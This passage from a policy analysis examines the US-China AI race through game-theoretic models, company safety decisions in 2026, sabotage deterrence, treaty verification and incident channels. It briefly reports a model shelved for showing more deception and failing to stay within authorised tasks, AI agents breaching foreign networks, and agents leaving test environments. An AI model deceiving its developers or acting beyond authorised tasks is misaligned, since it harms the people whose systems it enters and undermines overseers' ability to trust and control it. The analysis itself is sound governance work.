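The hopeful case also depends on the model's assumption that a country that catches up gains ability and understanding together. But a company that trains its AI on answers from a rival's AI may gain ability without learning how to control the system it builds. Its performance would then catch up while its deployments remained risky.

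People seem to take risks when they fall behind, though the evidence is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half but added to the risk of a setback. An opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly 80 to 90%. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

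Fernández Domingos and Han found this only after their two preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did players' general willingness to take risks. The effect of position was also less robust than the effect of the opponent's choice. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment didn't test whether people hold back to avoid a disaster they would share.

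### When rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

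Suppose that developing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast. By the paper's formula, the firms do better if both keep pace with safety research, as long as racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 5%. This holds even if neither firm cares about the public.

Self-interest alone doesn't guarantee two competing firms will slow down. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing stops being stable and both can hold back. In between, either outcome is stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

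In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a large lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by abandoning restraint. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals could be dangerous because the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint. The value of openness between the United States and China therefore depends on whether they can respond to what they learn, which is why verification matters so much for any agreement.

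### Who is racing whom

The models also rest on assumptions that fit AI imperfectly.

The simplest theoretical models of a race have a single winner, but AI has no agreed finish line. Companies overtake each other within weeks and continue to compete. This lowers the stakes of any one release, unless AI that improves itself eventually makes one lead permanent.

The losing country's system can also cause harm, and Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to allow for this. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of abilities, countries choose 45% less safety if both systems affect the risk equally than if only the winner's does. Each country bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

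The models mostly assume a disaster that ruins everyone. Many AI accidents would hurt one country or company more than others, but Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold when only the country that deploys the technology suffers. Developers' beliefs about the risk matter more, because a company that thinks the risk is negligible will race however much it has to lose.

Safety work doesn't always slow developers down. Customers want AI agents that stay within their instructions, so some safety work also improves the product. But making a technology safer can backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, both countries deploy their riskiest version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Slightly above 17%, the country that is behind can be willing to hold back. Lowering that chance from 18% to 16% could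 therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

The most important assumption for US-China convergence is that each country acts as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, Δ is the distance between the best team and the second best, and in 2026 both were usually American. For example, OpenAI nearly caught up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April.

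A Chinese company could still be the rival that limits the leader's safety if it is more hostile. With several followers, the leader's safety can't exceed the smallest value of Δ/e among them, where Δ is a follower's distance behind the leader and e is its enmity. Suppose a US follower is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.1, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The US follower would limit the leader's safety to 0.5, but the Chinese one would limit it to 0.33, even though it is six times as far behind. If the US follower's enmity were 0.5 instead, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.1, and the Chinese company would make no difference.

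Adding competitors usually increases the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public abilities, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also lead firms to delay a release to learn from a rival's experience, but that firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar. Distillation and shared methods make US and Chinese models more alike, which would make releasing too early more likely.

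AI labs could stay close without racing if they all published their discoveries immediately. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that do this slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none can get ahead. Chinese companies' open weights fall well short of this, since US companies keep their best methods private.

### What companies did in 2026

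In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The Center for AI Safety published a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited this decision.

The models suggest why a company might drop such a promise even if it took the danger seriously. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the lab gives up its position for a fraction of the benefit that a common rule would bring. Anthropic could have had other reasons, such as thinking the promise was badly designed. A company that drops a promise to pause can still pause. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, and in November it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

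OpenAI's decision in September suggests that a close race does not always make developers less careful. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved the model after safety tests. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

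OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.2 Astra contradicts the simplest model, in which a company with a rival close behind takes almost no safety precautions. But the delay was a modest sacrifice, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released the new model in November, about a month later than planned. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since a deceptive model is a poor product and another incident would have hurt a company that was already explaining several. The decision shows that competition hadn't removed all caution, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a delay of many months.

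The other known delays were short too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Anthropic's training delay was initially six weeks. A US company could have waited much longer without being overtaken by a Chinese company that was four to eight months behind, but another US company would have overtaken it in that time. So in 2026, competition among US companies probably limited their caution more than competition with China did.

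China's progress has more influence on government rules. Washington could end the race among US companies by setting one pace for all of them, but Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep the US lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they would take 69 months. The US lead over China is less than a year, so a 51-month delay that applied only to US companies could erase that lead long before the rule achieved its purpose.

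The industry has instead agreed on safety measures that don't limit the pace of development. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) promised safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties. Such measures may reduce risk much less than a common pace would. In the same model, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common pace cuts it to 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example, so the comparison between the two policies is more informative than any of the three numbers.

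### Is there a race at all?

Some researchers think the race between the two countries is partly a self-fulfilling belief. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled a chapter on it "The most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, describe how the idea of a race took hold in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as the best people. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

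In the basic model, a mistaken belief can be dangerous. Suppose the US leader is ahead by 0.3 and its Chinese rival has an enmity of only 0.3. The leader could choose complete safety, because the rival would not try to overtake it. But if the leader wrongly believes that the rival's enmity is 0.9, it cuts its safety to 0.33 and accepts a 67% chance of disaster. The belief becomes self-fulfilling if the rival takes this haste as a bid for dominance and becomes more hostile. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

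In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at intermediate levels of risk, firms race if they expect a race and hold back if they expect restraint, even when they understand each other's motives perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Critics of this view can point to both countries' actions. The United States restricts chip exports to China, China is building up its own chip industry, and Chinese companies have tried hard to match each new US model. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the race as real and predicts that it will intensify as part of a wider rivalry. If Beijing does decide to race, a US government that had assumed otherwise could not recover the lost time.

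Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "race" for two different contests. Companies in both countries are plainly racing to build and sell better models. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence before the United States does. Evidence of the commercial race doesn't settle what Beijing intends, which matters more for hostility between the two countries.

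*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing would be a mistake even if superintelligence could give one country a decisive military advantage, because its rival would then have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded. A rival that thought it could still win might hold off, so a close race may lower the risk of war. But the leader in a close race might lose, so both sides have to hurry, which may make developers less careful.

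During the Cold War, the United States both underestimated and overestimated its rival. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave its own programme a low priority. It then overestimated Soviet progress on long-range missiles. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. When US officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States kept building them anyway, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

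## Preserving a lead, deterring a rival or agreeing on limits

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles, which each side could by then count from space. A government in a dangerous race can negotiate a treaty like this, try to get far enough ahead to act cautiously, or threaten to sabotage any rival that approaches a decisive advantage.

These strategies depend on the gap between US and Chinese AI in different ways. The leading country needs a lead of enough months to use some of them for safety work. A country that would deter its rival by threatening sabotage has to detect a bid for dominance before it succeeds, and the parties to a treaty need time to respond if one of them cheats.

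### The case for a long lead

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip export controls and stopping distillation. That is two to three times most estimates of the present lag.

Part of the case for preserving a US lead concerns deliberate uses of AI rather than accidents. Repressive governments have always needed people to watch and arrest citizens, and AI could replace many of them. An army could put a new model to use within weeks. If a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of its ability to find and combine software flaws.

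The safety argument is partly the common one that a close race discourages testing and regulation. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they won the race, since only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. It thinks the United States can achieve a large lead because of hardware. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to chips and chipmaking tools affects the gap more than anything else the United States can control.

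Some groups that don't sell AI models make a similar case. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants to extend the country's lead to give it more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research.

Critics object mostly to what the case leaves out. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes Anthropic for urging Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming US advantage.

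### What Anthropic's delay bought

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers wanted to study.

On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, and it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, though no incident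 had prompted the delay.

The next day the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published its estimate of the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the postponement. It is much shorter than the delay because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff can look for better methods while they wait, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

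StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Starting a flagship model six weeks late is a real sacrifice for a company whose US rivals are close behind, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure also doesn't measure whether the delay will make the model safer, which was its purpose. But the delay gained almost none of the year or two that Amodei wants.

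In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a stronger measure that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Such waits slow progress more than delaying a single training run because they apply to every new model. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

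Those 126 days are about four months, which already matches the low end of estimates of China's lag. At the same ratio, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months per model, and a year is longer than most estimates of the lag. The current lead is therefore too short to cover the delay Amodei wants, unless China slows down too.

### How long a lead lasts if the leader stops

China would slow down somewhat, because part of its progress comes from learning from US models and methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that stops completely:

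catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the progress the follower gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes through its own research. If the two are equal, u is 1 and a six-month lead lasts 8.3 months. If 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, u is 4 and the same lead lasts 12 months. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower must rely on its own slower research.

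The paper uses the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure. Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies depend on US ones, and if they depend on them less than the paper assumes, the lead ends sooner.

If the leader has a year to spend on safety research, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 80%, when both countries race, to 29%. Both numbers rest on assumed risks, and the improvement also assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower instead goes on to complete its own system, the year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, because it makes the leader's AI safer but not the follower's.

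A leader can also lengthen its lead. In the same model, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower adds about three months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds a little over one month. On these numbers, better security at US companies would extend the US lead more than slowing China's access to chips would, although the model doesn't account for how difficult either would be.

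Some ways of slowing down make the leader safer but the world less safe. In the model, a rule that caps the leader's risk in any month lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with a rival also racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. A rule that researchers must use an older model has a similar effect, raising the global chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

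The older-model rule resembles Amodei's waiting period, so this result should seriously concern him, though the size of the effect depends on how long the wait is. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader limits capability research to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety, the global chance falls to 41%.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country trailing in AI will try to stop a rival it expects to gain permanent dominance through the technology. It can hack the rival's project, damage its equipment or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

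"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance, because each could sabotage a rival's attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make the situation more stable, the paper recommends that governments tell each other what they would treat as a bid for dominance, start with spying and covert sabotage before anything violent, and build large data centres away from cities.

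This strategy requires each country to be able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it in time, but it doesn't require a US lead. Detection is the weaker part, because a training run for a dangerous system looks much like one for a commercial system, whereas a nuclear attack in the Cold War would have been unmistakable. The decisive step could also be a better method, which satellites can't detect. If AI then speeds up its own development, the rival may have only weeks to notice. Waiting for proof could therefore take too long, but without it a government might attack an ordinary product launch.

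The damage may not last, either, because a company can keep copies of its model in several places and move the work to other data centres. A saboteur would have to strike repeatedly, and the victim would learn from each strike how the saboteur got in. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. For example, a leader whose AI becomes very good at defending networks might no longer fear a hacking attack, leaving its rival only the violent options.

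Those options could start a war between nuclear powers. Even a covert attack could escalate if the victim thought it was preparation for a larger one. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can avoid war by doing nothing. Here, a government has to attack first to carry out its threat, and has to decide when to do so from incomplete intelligence.

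A close follower that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, but its attack would be harder to interpret. If China were six months behind and set the US project back by a year, it would then be six months ahead. US officials would find it hard to tell whether China was trying to prevent US dominance or achieve its own, and they would have strong reason to strike back at Chinese data centres.

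The best argument for the proposal is that any country that pulls far ahead has to expect sabotage, whether or not anybody adopts the proposal as policy. This gives the leading country a reason to reassure its rival, and it weakens the case for a very long lead. It is a much weaker reason to rely on sabotage as the main protection against dangerous AI.

### Would two rivals keep an agreement?

Amodei's plan ends with the United States seeking coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland instead wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would resume development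 as slowly as possible without losing the race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether two self-interested countries would keep such a deal. In its main example, one country is six months ahead, and both agree to stop advancing for three years while continuing safety research. Each can comply or secretly go on. The outcomes have these values for either country:

| Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- |
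| It cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It complies while the other cheats | 0.6 |

The values come from assumed stakes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which they split evenly unless one of them cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Complying subtracts 0.2 from a country's value and racing subtracts 0.8. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, if both comply, and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0, if both race.

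Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does. Both end up racing, although both would prefer to comply.

With monitoring, a country that catches the other cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both get the racing value of 1.0. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is 32%, so inspectors can remove the incentive to cheat without being nearly certain of catching it. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Many governments would find that intolerable and would need more monitoring.

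The chance of catching a cheat in time depends on how intensive the monitoring is and how long the cheat needs:

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here m is the monitoring intensity, in expected discoveries per month, and w is the number of months before a cheating follower catches up. If w halves, m has to double to keep p at 32%. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between complying and racing.

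An agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, that condition is met only if a country that cheats would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Even then, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

### Why the warning time shrinks

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the agreement passes the test comfortably. But both countries keep adding chips, which they can legally use to serve customers and do safety research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can therefore do research four times as fast as at the start, with the same gap to close because the leader's AI has been frozen.

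| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of the monitoring needed | Will both countries pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9. Nobody has cheated by then and the visible gap hasn't changed, but the agreement is no longer worth what it costs to monitor. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds to month 31.8, where the example stops because the planned restart would come before a side that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

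A slow reaction also brings the date forward, from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering that the other has cheated. If both sides commit to doing the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check that too, the date moves later, to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

The dates are illustrative, since no evidence supports the particular values. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. A treaty that limited the number of new chips would therefore make the window shrink more slowly.

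The threat to restart may also not be credible. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. At that level of risk, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

### What a smaller gap does to an agreement

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the prices assumed in the example, neither country would sign an agreement on limits. They could sign one if monitoring cost half as much.

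If the two countries were exactly level, any secret progress would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. The agreement could then work only if a small lead were not decisive. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a cheat needed a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, but it could never start if a 6-month lead were enough.

A leader's advantage in computing power can partly make up for a short lead. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with equal computing power, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's. By the same formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need to be only about three months behind. China is close in models but far behind in chips, so the present gap favours an agreement more than the lag alone suggests. It becomes less favourable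 as China's chip industry grows.

This supports Anthropic's view that a lead helps negotiations, up to a point. It gives more warning of cheating, but it can also make cheating more attractive to the follower. If the leader could expect 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would have less to lose by breaking the agreement, and cooperation would end in month 2.9. A treaty may work best when the leader has time to respond but doesn't use its lead to claim most of the benefits.

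### What inspectors could check

The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart five years later. Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

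Chips are the easiest part to check. Few factories can make advanced ones, so inspectors can compare production and sales records with the chips they find installed. Smuggling makes the count less reliable, and China's growing domestic production means US sales records cover less of the total. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size, power lines and cooling equipment. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other country's cooperation.

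Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Inspectors could check this by requiring operators to keep records of each large training run, then repeating randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test such methods, none of which is ready for a treaty. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

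Algorithms are much harder to check, and as they improve, inspectors have to look for smaller groups of chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train when the agreement starts. If better methods cut that number threefold each year, a cheat needs only about 11,000 chips two years later. If they cut it 20-fold each year, the cheat needs only 250, which would fit in an ordinary building.

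Unreleased models are also hard to monitor, because a company could finish one before the agreement and keep a copy of its weights on a few hard drives. Running that model for secret research would look much like serving customers. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors have at some large banks. Anthropic has begun doing this. But a US company can admit an independent US group far more easily than someone Beijing trusts, and China would have to admit foreigners as well.

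Inspections also create security risks. An inspector who can confirm what a training run does may learn how to copy it, and a list of declared data centres would help anyone planning sabotage. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out this loss of security, which some scholars think explains why arms control agreements are rare.

### Cooperation that needs no inspectors

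The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies alone can't handle risks on this scale, and calls for verification methods that work between rivals who don't trust each other. Those methods will take years, but some useful cooperation can start sooner because it benefits each side even if the other does nothing in return.

Publishing safety research is the clearest example. A US company that shows Chinese developers how to stop an agent from leaving its test environment makes itself safer, and it doesn't have to check whether they publish anything in return. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is still 94% after the leader pauses for a year, if both countries complete their systems. It falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. Companies would have to hold back safety research that also makes models more capable.

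The same reasoning applies to warnings about flaws in software that both countries use, methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, and reports of accidents. A government might lie about an accident, but the government receiving the report can still compare it with its own intelligence and loses little by listening. A promise to stop training is different, because a country that believes a false one could lose its lead.

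IFP suggests that the US and Chinese governments use their talks to write common guidelines for handling a sudden jump in AI abilities, which each could follow without inspecting the other. Meanwhile, they could also use the talks to prepare the verification methods that a binding limit would need.

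## What the two governments have agreed, and how each uses the gap

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has promised the other that it will limit what its companies may train or release. The agreements are political statements, not treaties, so neither country would break a law by ignoring them, and none of them provides for inspections.

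| Date | Place | What they agreed | Who has confirmed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing, but officials held the first government talks on AI risk | Both |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| May 2026 | Beijing | To start a government dialogue on AI | Both |
| September 2026 | Washington | To continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Both |
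| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Apparently only the United States |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva talks took place on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, helped lead the US delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments announced no agreement and no second meeting.

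Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this agreement. Both governments described the agreement in almost the same words, which they have rarely done since.

The promise was easy to make, because neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It also doesn't cover the steps leading up to the decision. If an AI system gives a false warning and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still controls the decision but may make the wrong one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on detailed "red lines" instead, and to bring in other nuclear powers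 such as Britain, France and Russia.

The Lima statement reduces the risk of one unlikely but catastrophic form of loss of control. It does not address misuse by criminals or the commercial agents that caused the incidents of 2026.

### The dialogue announced in Beijing

Official talks on AI risk then stopped. Well before Trump's visit in May 2026, some Chinese experts wanted them to resume. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

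After the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry said Trump and Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between the two governments. The ministry didn't say what the dialogue would cover, but Bessent said the problem to solve was the spread of powerful models to non-state actors.

The two governments' accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both said they wanted "strategic stability", a phrase that the Americans took from Xi, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) bases this stability on "fairness and reciprocity", while Xi described it as having cooperation as its mainstay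 and only "moderate competition", according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). US chip controls fit the first description but are hard to reconcile with the second, so each government can accuse the other of breaking an understanding that the two did not share.

Bessent expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after 18. Although US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July, China's commerce ministry counts a session in New York on 20 September as the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led that session, as 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported. Neither government has published what the two sides said about AI. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams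 hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence, after the trade news.

The New York session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, whereas security and foreign-policy officials had led the Geneva talks. Bessent and He are senior enough to make promises that their governments will keep. But when AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, either side can hold back on safety to get something else, and a trade dispute could end the safety talks too.

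### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and the two governments published their results within a day of each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
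| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. But Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

The name could cause trouble in the incident channel. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more intelligent than people, and no such system caused the incidents of 2026, so an official who took "SI incident" literally would never have had to report anything. If the term means any incident involving AI, the channel could fill with trivial reports. Trump said in November that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree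 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on detail. If an AI agent got into a military network, the military link might matter more in the first hours than the link for AI incidents.

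### What an incident channel can do

The channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed so far. Its main purpose is to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. How well it does this depends on when a warning arrives.

Suppose US officials find an agent from a Chinese company inside a power company's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Beijing then tells them it was an accident. By Bayes' rule,

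new odds of an accident = old odds × (chance of this message after an accident / chance of this message after an attack)

Beijing would send such a message after, say, 90% of accidents. But a guilty government would often send it too, because denial is easy. If it did so after 60% of attacks, the message would be 1.5 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, and receiving it would raise the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

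A warning that arrives before US officials have noticed anything is much more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own attack. If it did so 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18 and the probability of an accident would rise to about 95%. These percentages are made up, but early warnings will be more credible than late explanations as long as attackers prefer to stay hidden.

In 2026, companies were far too slow to provide early warnings. Australia, a US ally, heard only in September that the OpenAI agent had breached its health portal in June. Governments can't pass on warnings they haven't received, so the channel would need domestic rules that make companies report quickly when their agents enter foreign systems. California's 24-hour deadline wouldn't apply to many break-ins, because it covers only incidents that put people in immediate physical danger.

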